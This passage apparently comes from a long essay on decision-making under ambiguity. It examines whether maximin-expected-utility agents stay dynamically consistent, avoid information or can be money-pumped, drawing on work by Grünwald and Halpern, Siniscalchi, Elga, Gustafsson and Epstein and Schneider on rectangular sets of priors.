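But the mystery coin has already landed when the bookmaker tosses the fair one, so its weighting is fixed and nobody can adjust h to suit the result. An agent that refuses after looking is acting as if it were in the second game when its situation matches the first. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that in most practical cases there is no bookmaker, only an agent that doesn't know which distribution holds and prepares for the worst. Their analysis therefore helps an agent decide which plan suits its situation,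 but it does not explain why an agent that re-ranks its options after each piece of news would stick to that plan.

They do identify sets of priors for which the timing makes no difference. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the signals from one member and the conditional probabilities given each signal from any member, possibly a different one for each signal. With a rectangular set, any rule that is optimal after the signal is also optimal in advance, whatever the losses are. If every prior also gives every signal a positive probability, the two kinds of optimal rule coincide. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had proved a closely related result in 2003.

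The set in the fair-coin example is not rectangular, because each prior uses the same h after heads and after tails. Making it rectangular requires adding priors in which h is 0.4 if the fair coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails. Accepting without looking then has a worst case of −6 cents, so the agent refuses from the start. This removes the conflict, but the agent gives up the 5 cents and must allow for a connection between two coins that it knows are unrelated.

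Rectangularity is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Suppose an agent is sure that Y does not depend on a fair coin toss, and has two priors, one under which Y is certainly 0 and one under which Y is certainly 1. This set is not rectangular, because it would also need a prior under which Y is 0 after heads and 1 after tails. Yet Grünwald and Halpern show that whatever is optimal for this agent after the toss is also optimal before it.

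Grünwald and Halpern also give a condition under which some optimal plan ignores the signal. The condition is that, for every probability the priors assign to Y, the set contains a prior that gives Y that same probability and makes it independent of the signal. The fair-coin example meets this condition. If Y is whether the agent's bet wins, every prior gives it a probability of one half, and under the prior with h = 0.5 winning is independent of the fair coin. So a plan that ignores the fair coin must be among the best in advance, and in the table above it is the best. In a variation on the Monty Hall problem, the puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, they find that the best advance plan neither conditions on the evidence nor ignores it.

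### Hammond's theorem

These conflicts also arise outside the examples with coins and bookies. In the 1988 version of his theorem, Peter Hammond showed that an agent whose choices are dynamically consistent and separable in every decision problem must satisfy independence.

Suppose that with probability p an agent will get to choose between lotteries L1 and L2, and that otherwise it will receive L3. If the choice comes up, a separable agent compares L1 with L2 and ignores both p and L3, which it can no longer receive. A dynamically consistent agent carries out whichever plan it ranked higher at the start. An agent with both properties must therefore have ranked "L1 if I get to choose, otherwise L3" above "L2 if I get to choose, otherwise L3" exactly when it prefers L1 to L2. If it also values a plan only by the prizes and probabilities the plan leads to, which economists call reduction, then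 its preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

MMEU satisfies independence when all probabilities are known, so the version of the argument that applies to it replaces the known probability p with an event of uncertain probability, and the conclusion becomes Savage's sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, illustrates the argument with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each black or yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives x, which is either 0 or 1. If it is not yellow, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black, winning 1 if correct.

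A separable agent that learns the ball is not yellow makes the same bet whatever x is. If it is also dynamically consistent, it must rank the two plans in the same order for both values of x. One plan wins on red and the other on black, and when x is 1 both also win on yellow. So the agent must favour red in both of Ellsberg's choices or black in both, which most people do not do.

An MMEU agent that updates prior by prior keeps separability but breaks its plan. After it hears that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3, so it bets on red. If x is 1, however, it originally planned to bet on black, because the worst-case expected utility was 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red.

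Siniscalchi had said in an earlier exchange that one can keep only two of three things: separability, dynamic consistency, and the freedom to have any ambiguity-averse preferences at all. Economists and philosophers have tried giving up each of the three.

| Remedy | Kept | Given up |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only special sets of priors | Separability, and dynamic consistency in a restricted form | Some ambiguity-averse preferences |
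| Update in a way that depends on the original plan | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
| Resolute choice | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
| Sophisticated choice | Separability | Dynamic consistency |

Epstein and Schneider are the best-known advocates of special sets of priors. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed updating rules that depend on the plan. A commenter in the LessWrong thread blamed the fair-coin problem on updating rather than on MMEU, a view that also leads towards giving up separability.

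Siniscalchi defends sophisticated choice, in which an agent takes into account what it will later choose. For example, the agent in the urn problem might also have a safe alternative that pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black and 1 if it is yellow, so its worst case is 1/2. When x is 1, the agent would most like to wait and then bet on black, which is worth 2/3. But it foresees that after waiting it would bet on red, which is worth 1/3, so it takes the safe alternative. A naive agent would wait, expecting 2/3, and end up with 1/3.

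Critics complain that sophisticated choice treats a person as a series of selves playing a game against each other. Siniscalchi answers by looking only at how an agent ranks whole decision problems at the start. Suppose the agent places no value on being able to bet on black after the news if it can also bet on red, but would be glad if someone removed the bet on red. Together, these preferences show that it expects to choose red and wishes it would not. We can observe this without assuming more than one self.

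### Is it irrational to avoid information?

In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued against the view that Ellsberg's choosers are responding rationally to ambiguity. They argued that anyone who accepts this view must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a choice.

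Their example of avoiding information uses the same urn, with a $10 prize on yellow in every case. The agent can bet on red or black now, or wait to hear whether the ball is yellow and bet only if it is not. If it bets now, it chooses black and expects at least $6.67. If it waits, it will choose red when the ball is not yellow, so its worst-case expected winnings are $3.33. It would therefore pay up to $3.33 not to hear.

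Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this choice does not show a dislike of information, because the two options differ in more than what the agent learns. If the agent bets without hearing, it acts on its present preferences, whereas waiting means acting on preferences that it does not now endorse. He compares this to preferring an even chance of $10 or nothing to $2 for certain, which does not show that a person enjoys risk, because the risky option also has a higher average payoff. To test whether the agent dislikes information itself, we should let it commit to a bet under both options and see whether it still avoids hearing. In this example it would be indifferent.

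For an agent with complete and transitive preferences, information can lower the value of its situation only if it cannot commit to a plan. If it can commit, it can always choose a plan that does the same thing whatever it learns, so information only adds to the plans available to it.

Siniscalchi also points out that the information in the original example is useless, even to an agent that can commit. He therefore changes the example so that the information matters. In his version, the agent chooses between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins only on black. It can choose immediately or wait until it hears whether the ball is yellow.

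| Situation | Final bet wins on | Worst-case chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No information | red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Information, with commitment | black or yellow | 2/3 |
| Information, without commitment | red or yellow | 1/3 |

Information could double the agent's worst-case chance of winning, because the agent could choose the black bet if the ball is not yellow and the other bet if it is. But if the agent can't commit to this plan, it will choose red on hearing that the ball is not yellow, so it gains nothing from the information. Siniscalchi has another example in which the lack of commitment cancels only part of the information's value, so a sophisticated MMEU agent does not always turn information away.

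Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. In passages that Siniscalchi quotes, they accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving has a physical cause that reflection is unlikely to remove. But they argue that an agent invents its set of priors and updating rule to help it think, and can replace them if it dislikes the results. They conclude that people who can plan for every contingency are "unlikely to persist in ambiguity aversion when perceiving their dynamic inconsistency."

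Siniscalchi sees no principled distinction between the two kinds of urge, since both come from processes in the brain. He also agrees that agents can discard a model they dislike. For that reason, he thinks decision theorists should study only the preferences that remain after an agent has had every chance to revise them. If an agent has reflected on its inconsistency and kept its preferences, calling it irrational for being inconsistent only expresses a taste for consistency.

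This is a good defence of someone who already has such preferences and means to keep them. It helps much less with reflective stability, because it assumes that the agent has reconsidered and decided not to change, which is the point at issue. The value of commitment that Siniscalchi relies on is itself a reason to change. By its own present standard, the agent gains if it can stop itself from applying MMEU afresh after the news. If it cannot, it may have to avoid the news. In Siniscalchi's modified urn, an agent that stays uninformed has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/3, while an agent that first binds itself to the plan and then listens has a chance of 2/3. The agent only has to bind itself to that one plan, so it need not become an expected-utility maximiser.

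## Can a worst-case agent be led to pay for what it could have kept for free?

An agent that turns down good bets may end up poorer than it could have been, but that alone does not make it a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you need not show irrationality. One well-known pair of bets meets this requirement but fails to exploit an MMEU agent. A trader can exploit the agent only if new information arrives between its choices.

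### Two bets in a row

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bookmaker offers bet A and, as soon as the agent answers, bet B. The agent knows both offers are coming, learns nothing about H between them, and values every dollar equally. Taking both bets yields a sure $5, so refusing both leaves the agent $5 worse off whether or not H is true. As with Soares's two bets on one coin, no single prior justifies refusing both.

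Elga gives the agent a range of 10% to 80% for H. He claims that many rules for choosing with such a range, including MMEU, permit refusing both bets. At first sight the worst cases support him:

| Position | H true | H false | Expected, 10% | Expected, 80% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −10 | +15 | +12.50 | −5 | −5 |
| Bet B only | +15 | −10 | −7.50 | +10 | −7.50 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
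| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet on its own is worse than no bet, but an agent that looks ahead and counts the bets it already holds will accept both. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because B would lower its worst case from 0 to −7.50. If it has accepted A, it will accept B, because B would raise its worst case from −5 to 5. Accepting A therefore leads to a sure $5, while refusing A leads to nothing. Naive and resolute agents also accept both bets, because that is the best plan at the start and nothing happens to change it. Only a myopic agent, which treats each offer as if it were the last, refuses both.

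The same result holds for other numbers. As long as no news arrives, an MMEU agent gives each final position in the series one fixed value, so working backwards always leads it to the position with the highest value.

Elga argues against all rules for choosing without exact probabilities, not just MMEU, and concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. Some of these rules let the agent refuse both bets. Others fix its betting odds exactly, for instance by using the midpoint of its probability range. An agent with a range of 10% to 80% would then pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga finds it odd that evidence too vague to fix a probability should fix a price. The agent could also plan to accept B if it refuses A.

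Elga argues against such plans using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused bet A and now faces bet B. In another, she faces bet B without having heard of A. Her beliefs and the sums she could win or lose are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality must permit the same choices in both. A plan that requires her to take B only in the first situation violates this requirement.

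An MMEU agent passes, because it refuses B in both of Sally's situations. It accepts B only when it already holds A, and then the outcomes differ, since B turns a gamble into a sure $5. Lowest expected values do not simply add up, so A and B are worth −5 and −7.50 separately but 5 together. A critic might object that B adds the same $15 or −$10 to the agent's wealth whether or not it holds A. That objection works for a Bayesian that values every dollar equally, because expected values add up, but a critic who insists that B must be worth the same in both cases has assumed that MMEU is wrong. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reply that Elga assumes too much, and that an agent without exact probabilities can make reasonable series of choices.

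### A money pump that uses news

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, add news to the series. Their argument concerns two propositions, H and U, where the agent's evidence about U is more ambiguous. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent prefers a bet on H to the same bet on U, and also prefers a bet against H to the same bet against U.
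- Its preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns something.
- Its preferences over final outcomes do not change over time.
- Once it has learned something, its ranking of two options depends only on what they pay in the states that are still possible. Elga and Gustafsson call this Learning Elimination. It applies to any news the agent did not treat as negligible beforehand.
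- It always prefers an option to the same option with a penalty attached. If it prefers one option to another, some penalty is small enough to leave that preference in place.
- It chooses rationally at every point that it can reach without first choosing irrationally.
- It makes sophisticated choices.
- It knows all of this, and it knows the whole series of choices it faces.

The assumption about penalties excludes agents that use ambiguity only to break ties. Elga and Gustafsson set these agents aside because some expected-utility maximiser would behave the same way.

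To see how the money pump works on an MMEU agent, let H be the event that a fair coin landed heads, and U the event that Soares's mystery coin landed heads. The coins are independent, and the chance of U is between 0.4 and 0.6. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so whichever side the agent backs, a bet on the fair coin has a worst-case expected value of $50, and a bet on the mystery coin has one of $40.

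The agent starts with a bet that pays $100 if the fair coin lands heads but costs $1 whatever happens. At the first choice, it can pay another $1 and leave with its bet. If it declines, a referee who can see both coins announces whether they landed the same way up. The agent can then keep its bet or exchange it, at no charge, for a bet on the mystery coin without the $1 cost. An agent that declines every offer keeps its original bet and pays nothing more.

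| Holding | Worst case before the news | After "same" | After "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-coin bet, less $2 | 48 | 38 | 38 |
| Fair-coin bet, less $1 | 49 | 39 | 39 |
| Mystery-coin bet | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The announcement makes the fair coin as ambiguous as the mystery coin. If the coins match, the fair-coin bet wins exactly when the mystery coin landed heads; if they differ, it wins exactly when the mystery coin landed tails. Either way, its chance of winning now ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so its value drops from 49 to 39, and the agent will exchange it for the mystery-coin bet at 40. The agent foresees this at the first choice, where it values declining at 40, because it would end up with the mystery-coin bet, and paying at 48. So it pays a dollar to keep the bet it started with. The flaw in the starting bet matters because without it the two bets would tie after the news, and the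 agent might keep its own. With this starting bet, the agent would pay any fee below $9.

The agent could also have done better than keeping its bet by exchanging only after "same". When the coins match, the mystery-coin bet pays the same as the agent's own bet, without the $1 cost, so this plan is worth $49.50 under every prior. The agent cannot use the plan because it knows that it would also exchange after "different".

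Elga and Gustafsson prove that every agent meeting their assumptions faces a reversal of this kind. If the agent learns that H and U are both true or both false, a bet on H and a bet on U pay the same, so it has no preference between them. The same holds for the bets against H and against U. If it instead learns that exactly one of them is true, a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. Suppose that it then likes the bet on U at least as much as the bet on H. Its original preference for betting on H is then lost whichever news it receives. If it instead prefers the bet on H, it must also prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, so its original preference for betting against H is lost whichever news it receives. Swapping H and U gives the same result for an agent that seeks ambiguity.

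MMEU satisfies these assumptions if the agent updates prior by prior. Its ranking is complete and transitive, a penalty lowers an option's value by exactly its own amount, and each updated prior ignores the states the agent has ruled out. Learning Elimination constrains only preferences after learning, unlike the sure-thing principle, which MMEU violates. Elga and Gustafsson illustrate Learning Elimination with a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 500. Someone who learns that the number is 5 or 18 has no reason to compare two tickets by what they would pay if it were 6. This seems just as sensible for an agent that dislikes ambiguity.

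The argument does not carry over directly to minimax regret. A minimax-regret agent comparing two bets at a time prefers the bet on H to the bet on U only if H's probability can exceed U's by more than U's can exceed H's. For the bets against H and U, this condition is reversed, so the agent cannot have both of the preferences in the first assumption. It can have them if all four bets are on one menu, but that never happens in the pump. With such a menu in the coin example, the largest regret would be $10 for either fair-coin bet and $20 for either mystery-coin bet.

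### What would the agent do after a mistake?

Backward-induction arguments often assume that an agent expects to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore objected to this, asking why an agent that has just made a mistake should trust itself not to make another. His objection matters for money pumps. Gustafsson describes one with repeated offers, and shows that an agent escapes it if the agent expects to choose badly after a first bad choice.

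Elga and Gustafsson avoid the assumption by having the rational choice end the series. Suppose it is rational for the agent to decline at the first choice. The agent can then reach the second choice without having made a mistake, so it will choose rationally there and take the mystery-coin bet. But it can foresee this, and it prefers paying to taking that bet, so declining was not rational. The proof therefore doesn't depend on what the agent would do after an irrational choice.

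A different series of trades costs naive and myopic agents money. The agent starts with a bet on the mystery coin plus a $1 bonus, worth $41 in total. A trader offers to exchange both for the flawed fair-coin bet, worth $49, and the agent accepts. After the announcement, the fair-coin bet is worth $39, so the agent exchanges it for a plain mystery-coin bet worth $40. It then holds its original bet but has lost the $1 bonus.

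The 2026 argument shows that sophisticated choice does not protect ambiguity-averse agents from options that are worse in every state, although Al-Najjar and Weinstein had thought it did. One could still object that the agent was never able to keep its bet for free, because at the first choice it cannot control what it will do at the second. Gustafsson answers the same objection to an earlier pump by agreeing that the first payment is rational for an agent with such preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because they make the free option unavailable.

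An agent that chooses resolutely avoids the pump because it can carry out the plan worth $49.50. Gustafsson argues in his book that resolute choice is not a good solution. Elga and Gustafsson concede that their conclusion needs further arguments to show that suitable agents without ambiguity aversion are safe from pumps, and to answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

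### A method that remembers

A 2012 LessWrong post, *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, had claimed the opposite. The post presents a method that makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn and, it claims, is never money-pumped.

The method gives each event a pair of probabilities instead of one. In the post's version of the urn, green and blue replace black and yellow. Green gets 4/9 and 2/9, blue gets 2/9 and 4/9, and red gets 1/3 twice. The author calls these pairs "oriented intervals" because green and blue have the same two numbers in opposite order. Pairs add term by term, so the uncertainty about green cancels the uncertainty about blue. Among bets with the same prizes, the agent picks the one whose smaller probability is highest.

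| Bet wins on | First number | Second number | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Red or blue | 5/9 | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| Green or blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent therefore prefers red to green, and green or blue to red or blue. At a single moment this is MMEU with two priors, one given by the first numbers and the other by the second. The method also updates these probabilities prior by prior.

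Like the MMEU agent facing Elga's bets, this agent takes the bets it already holds into account when it considers a new one. A commenter tried to exploit it by offering two bets at $2.50 each, one paying $9 on green and the other $9 on blue. The author replied that the agent would refuse either bet alone but take both together. If it did not know that the second offer was coming, it could miss the profit, but the author denied that this was a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

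The agent's holdings have two expected utilities, one for each prior. When news arrives, ordinary MMEU and the 2012 method both recalculate them, but the 2012 method then adds an adjustment that restores the gap between them to its size before the news. The post calls this adjustment a "virtual interval".

Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 9 units if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is green, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is blue. The bet is worth 3 under both priors. The coin lands heads, which leaves the agent with a bet on green, worth 4 under one prior and 2 under the other. A plain MMEU agent would value this at its worst case, 2, and pay up to 1 unit to exchange it for a new bet that depends on another coin toss and is worth 3 under both priors. The 2012 method subtracts 1 from values under the first prior and adds 1 to values under the second. The bet on green is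 then worth 3 under both priors, while the new bet is worth 2 and 4, so the agent keeps the bet on green.

The post compares this to an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Once the coin has landed, she does not want to toss again, because the toss was fair and knowing the result does not change that.

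According to the post, the method is dynamically consistent, and a short calculation supports this for a single piece of news. Let the agent's holdings be worth w₁ under one prior and w₂ under the other, with w₁ ≥ w₂. The gap between the two values is the same after the news, so the agent strictly prefers an exchange then only if it raises the second value and lowers the first by less than w₁ − w₂. Averaged over everything the agent might have learned, such exchanges raise the second value above w₂ and cannot bring the first down to w₂. So the plan that includes these exchanges already had a higher worst case at the start than the plan without them.

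The method also survives the 2026 pump. Take the two priors to be those that give the mystery coin a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of heads. Before the announcement, the flawed fair-coin bet is worth 49 under both. The adjusted values afterwards are:

| Announcement | Keep the flawed bet | Exchange it for the mystery-coin bet |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 49 and 49 | 50 and 50 |
| Different | 49 and 49 | 30 and 70 |

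The agent exchanges after "same" and keeps its bet after "different". This is the plan worth $49.50, so the agent has no reason to pay at the first choice.

The method avoids this by violating Learning Elimination. Suppose two agents use the method, one having bet that the fair coin landed heads and the other that it landed tails. Both learn that the fair coin and the mystery coin landed differently, and each can now choose between a bet that the mystery coin landed heads and a bet that it landed tails. They have the same evidence and the same options, yet each prefers the bet equivalent to the one it already held. Their preferences differ because each agent still considers what its original bet would have paid if the coins had matched, even though it now knows they didn't.

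The method is therefore a maximin rule at each moment, but it does not reapply MMEU from scratch when the agent learns something. Like other remedies that depend on the original plan, it also violates separability. One commenter objected that it lets an irrelevant coin toss affect a decision, which resembles Elga's complaint about Sally. The author replied that probabilities do not always determine what to do in ambiguous cases, and that an agent may use a record of its past to decide when they don't. This reply is coherent, but a critic who finds Learning Elimination obvious will not accept it.

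### How much can the agent lose?

Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, distinguishes two kinds of pump by how often a trader can use them. A strong money pump returns both parties to exactly where they started before any of their lotteries has come due, so the trader can run it again immediately. A weak money pump returns the victim to where it would have been without trading, but lotteries may have come due along the way. The trader can use it only once for each set-up, which may recur regularly or never.

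Armstrong proves that an agent with complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong pumps exactly when its preferences are transitive. An agent whose preferences are also transitive is immune to weak pumps exactly when those preferences satisfy independence. MMEU is transitive, so no cycle of ordinary trades can drain its money. Armstrong's weak-pump result concerns lotteries with known probabilities, and MMEU satisfies independence for these, so the danger for MMEU comes from ambiguous bets like those in the 2026 argument. His weak pump assumes that the agent does not look ahead, and he notes that an agent that looks ahead can compensate.

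The 2026 series for naive and myopic agents is a weak pump, since the agent ends up with its original bet after hearing some news. But the trader may need only another fair coin to repeat it. The announcement tells the agent whether the coins matched, and the agent's range for the mystery coin stays at 0.4 to 0.6. The trader can then offer a bet on a second fair coin, have the referee announce whether it matches the mystery coin, and collect another dollar. Fees lower the value of every option equally, so they never make the agent stop. If the trader can keep finding fair coins and the referee keeps announcing, a naive agent can lose any amount on a single mystery coin.

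A sophisticated agent is harder to place in Armstrong's scheme because it can lose money repeatedly, but only up to a limit. It pays before any news arrives, so the trader can threaten to have the referee speak again and ask for another dollar. If the agent knows how many threats are coming, it will pay $1 up to eight times, which takes the value of its bet from 49 to 41. With more threats, paying every time would leave it no better off than the mystery-coin bet, worth 40. The limit is lower when the agent is less uncertain. If the chance of heads on the mystery coin ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51, the fair-coin bet would be worth only $1 more than the mystery-coin bet before the news, and the penalties would have to total less than that.

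In the comments on his post, Armstrong considers someone who pays because uncertainty makes them nervous. He says one can describe the trader as exploiting this person or as selling them relief, and that most people see the trade as a service at the time and as a money pump afterwards. The sophisticated MMEU agent likewise gets something for its dollar, namely protection from an exchange it does not now want to make. It would not need this protection if it could rely on itself to refuse the exchange when the coins differ.

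## Which sets of probabilities make worst-case choice consistent over time?

An MMEU agent pays to avoid news when it expects the news to change its ranking of its options. This never happens when the set of priors is rectangular. The agent can condition every prior on the news, apply MMEU again, and still find that its original plan is best.

Suppose the agent will hear exactly one of several signals, E₁ to Eₙ. Write p(Eᵢ) for the probability that a prior p gives to a signal, and p(· | Eᵢ) for its conditional probabilities once that signal has arrived. A set C is rectangular if, for any priors p₀, p₁, …, pₙ in C, it also contains

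p₀(E₁) × p₁(· | E₁) + … + p₀(Eₙ) × pₙ(· | Eₙ).

A set with only one prior meets this condition trivially, because there is nothing to recombine.

### Taking the worst case stage by stage

Let V(f) be the lowest expected utility of a plan f over C, and let V(f | Eᵢ) be its lowest expected utility over the updated priors after signal Eᵢ. If C is rectangular,

V(f) = min Σ p₀(Eᵢ) × V(f | Eᵢ), where the minimum runs over all p₀ in C.

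This holds because the conditional probabilities after one signal do not restrict those after another. The lowest total therefore combines the worst conditional probabilities after every signal with the worst probabilities for the signals themselves. The agent can find the worst case after each signal first, then work backwards.

Now suppose plan f is at least as good as plan g after every signal. Then V(f | Eᵢ) ≥ V(g | Eᵢ) for each i, so V(f) ≥ V(g). This rules out the reversal in the fair-coin conflict and in the money pump that uses news, where the agent prefers one plan at the start and then switches to the other whatever signal it receives.

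If the set is not rectangular, V(f) can be higher than the value calculated stage by stage, because a single prior must apply to all the branches and may not be the worst one for each.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, proved that rectangularity is also necessary for dynamic consistency under four conditions. At every point, the agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and depend only on what is still possible. Its tastes over known lotteries do not change, and it treats no possible event as negligible. An agent is dynamically consistent and meets these conditions exactly when it uses MMEU with a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors, all of which give every possible event a positive probability, and updates prior by prior. The journal version (Epstein and Schneider 2003) compares this with the familiar result that an expected utility maximiser's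 preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when it updates its prior by Bayes' rule. They see their model as the counterpart of the Bayesian one for agents facing ambiguity. However, Bayes' rule keeps a Bayesian consistent whatever its prior and whatever it is about to learn, while an MMEU agent needs a set of priors that is rectangular for the information it expects to receive.

### The cost in the fair-coin example

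Any set of priors has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, so an agent can always become consistent by enlarging its set. In the fair-coin example, the enlarged set allows the mystery coin one chance of heads if the fair coin lands heads, h₁, and another if it lands tails, h₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected value of accepting either bet becomes

½(110h₁ − 50) + ½(110(1 − h₂) − 50) = 5 + 55(h₁ − h₂) cents.

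If h₁ and h₂ are equal, this is the familiar 5 cents. If h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.6, it is −6.

| Plan | Worst case, original set | Worst case, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either bet | +5 | −6 |
| Accept only bet 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Accept only bet 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

The agent now plans from the start to refuse both bets, so it has no reason to avoid looking, but it gives up the 5 cents. By the formula, to justify refusing, the agent would have to suspect that the mystery coin's chance of heads is at least 9 percentage points lower after the fair coin lands heads than after it lands tails.

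The same enlargement protects the agent from Elga and Gustafsson's pump, in which a referee announces whether the two coins landed the same way up. The enlarged set lets the mystery coin's chance of heads differ between the two announcements. Under some of the added priors, the fair coin then has only a 40% chance of landing heads. Before any announcement, the flawed fair-coin bet is worth $39 instead of $49, while the mystery-coin bet is still worth $40. The agent won't pay a dollar to keep the flawed bet, because it already prefers the mystery-coin bet. It avoids the pump by giving up its preference for a plain bet on the fair coin over one on the mystery coin, which is the preference that Elga and Gustafsson's proof starts from.

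Epstein and Schneider think such an agent need not believe that one coin influences the other. They distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. The second set also reflects how the agent reasons, including its habit of working backwards from later choices. On this reading, the added priors reflect how the agent plans rather than a suspicion that the coins are linked. This answers the objection that the agent holds a false belief, but the agent still loses the 5 cents. A sophisticated agent with the original set also works backwards, but it accepts before looking if it is allowed to, and so keeps the 5 cents.

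The enlarged set is easier to accept when conditions might change between observations. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that rises or falls by one at each step, where the agent knows only an interval for the chance of a rise. The agent can choose any interval for the next step at each point, and together these intervals determine exactly one rectangular set. Suppose the interval is always 0.4 to 0.6, and a ticket pays $1 if the first two moves differ. If the chance of a rise is unknown but fixed, the ticket's expected value is at least 48 cents. The rectangular set also allows the chance to change after the first move, which lowers the minimum to 40 cents. The lower value is reasonable for a market that may change, but too pessimistic for two tosses of the same coin.

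An agent with a constant interval also never learns, since even a thousand rises in a row don't change the interval. Rectangularity does not prevent learning, because Epstein and Schneider's model allows the interval to depend on past observations, but the agent must still decide how the interval should respond to evidence.

### The cost in Ellsberg's urn

Suppose an agent betting on a draw from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, will learn whether the ball drawn is yellow. Let t be the chance that it is not yellow, and let q be the chance that it is red given that it is not yellow. In the original set, t and q each range from 1/3 to 1, but their product is always 1/3, the known chance of red. The enlarged set lets them vary independently.

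| Bet wins on | Chance of winning | Worst case, original set | Worst case, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | tq | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | t(1 − q) | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − t(1 − q) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 1 − tq | 2/3 | 0 |

The 1/9 for red takes t = 1/3 from the prior under which all 60 doubtful balls are yellow, and q = 1/3 from the prior under which they are all black. The zero for black or yellow takes t from the all-black prior and q from the all-yellow one. If all 60 are black, the ball cannot be yellow, and if all 60 are yellow, a ball that is not yellow must be red. The combined prior therefore makes red certain, although each of the two original priors gives red a probability of only 1/3.

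With the enlarged set, the agent still prefers red to black, but it now also prefers red or yellow to black or yellow. It no longer shows the second half of the Ellsberg pattern, which was one of the main reasons for using MMEU. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and illustrate it with a milder set of priors, in which the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the enlargement, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/2 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow. Afterwards, the figures are 1/2 and 4/9, so the ranking reverses here too. Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, although they find it natural in most models of macroeconomics and finance.

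Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, approach the enlargement from another direction. They treat each prior as the opinion of an expert, such as a climate scientist advising a government. If every expert gives one policy a higher expected utility than another, the government prefers that policy. If they disagree, it applies MMEU. To avoid choices that the government will regret after hearing the news, Bastianello and colleagues add experts to the panel, subject to these conditions:

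- Ex-ante coherence: the larger panel judges bets on the signals just as the original panel did.
- Ex-post coherence: once a signal has arrived, any ranking on which the original experts agree is one on which the larger panel agrees.
- Prudence: the larger panel never agrees on a ranking unless the original panel did.

Prudence requires the panel to keep all its original experts. Coherence requires that every opinion a new expert holds, whether about the signals or about what follows each signal, is already held by some original expert. By the theorem, adding every expert these conditions allow produces the smallest rectangular set containing the original set.

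Bastianello and colleagues also consider a harder comparison in the urn, between a bet on red alone and a bet on black or yellow. Under every prior in the original set, red wins with probability 1/3 and black or yellow with probability 2/3. But with the enlarged set, the worst-case probabilities are 1/9 for red and 0 for black or yellow, so the agent prefers red. Bastianello and colleagues interpret this as the effect of an information structure that adds ambiguity. If a win paid $90, the agent would give up $30 in expected winnings, even though it knew both chances exactly before it considered the news. The result depends on extreme uncertainty about the urn. With Epstein and Schneider's milder set, the worst cases are 1/5 for red and 4/9 for black or yellow, so the agent makes the better choice.

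Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci argued in 2008 that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. In a passage that Bastianello and colleagues quote, they object that requiring it for every comparison strongly constrains how an agent's attitude to ambiguity may change with news. The comparison between red and black-or-yellow supports their objection. Both chances were known, so ambiguity did not affect the original ranking, yet the enlargement reversed it.

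### Each set suits one schedule of news

If the agent will instead learn whether the ball is red, its set of probabilities doesn't need to be enlarged. In the original set, red always has a probability of exactly 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 can be divided between black and yellow in any way. The set is therefore already rectangular for this news, and the agent keeps the full Ellsberg pattern. So two agents with the same evidence about the same urn can bet differently because they expect to learn different things.

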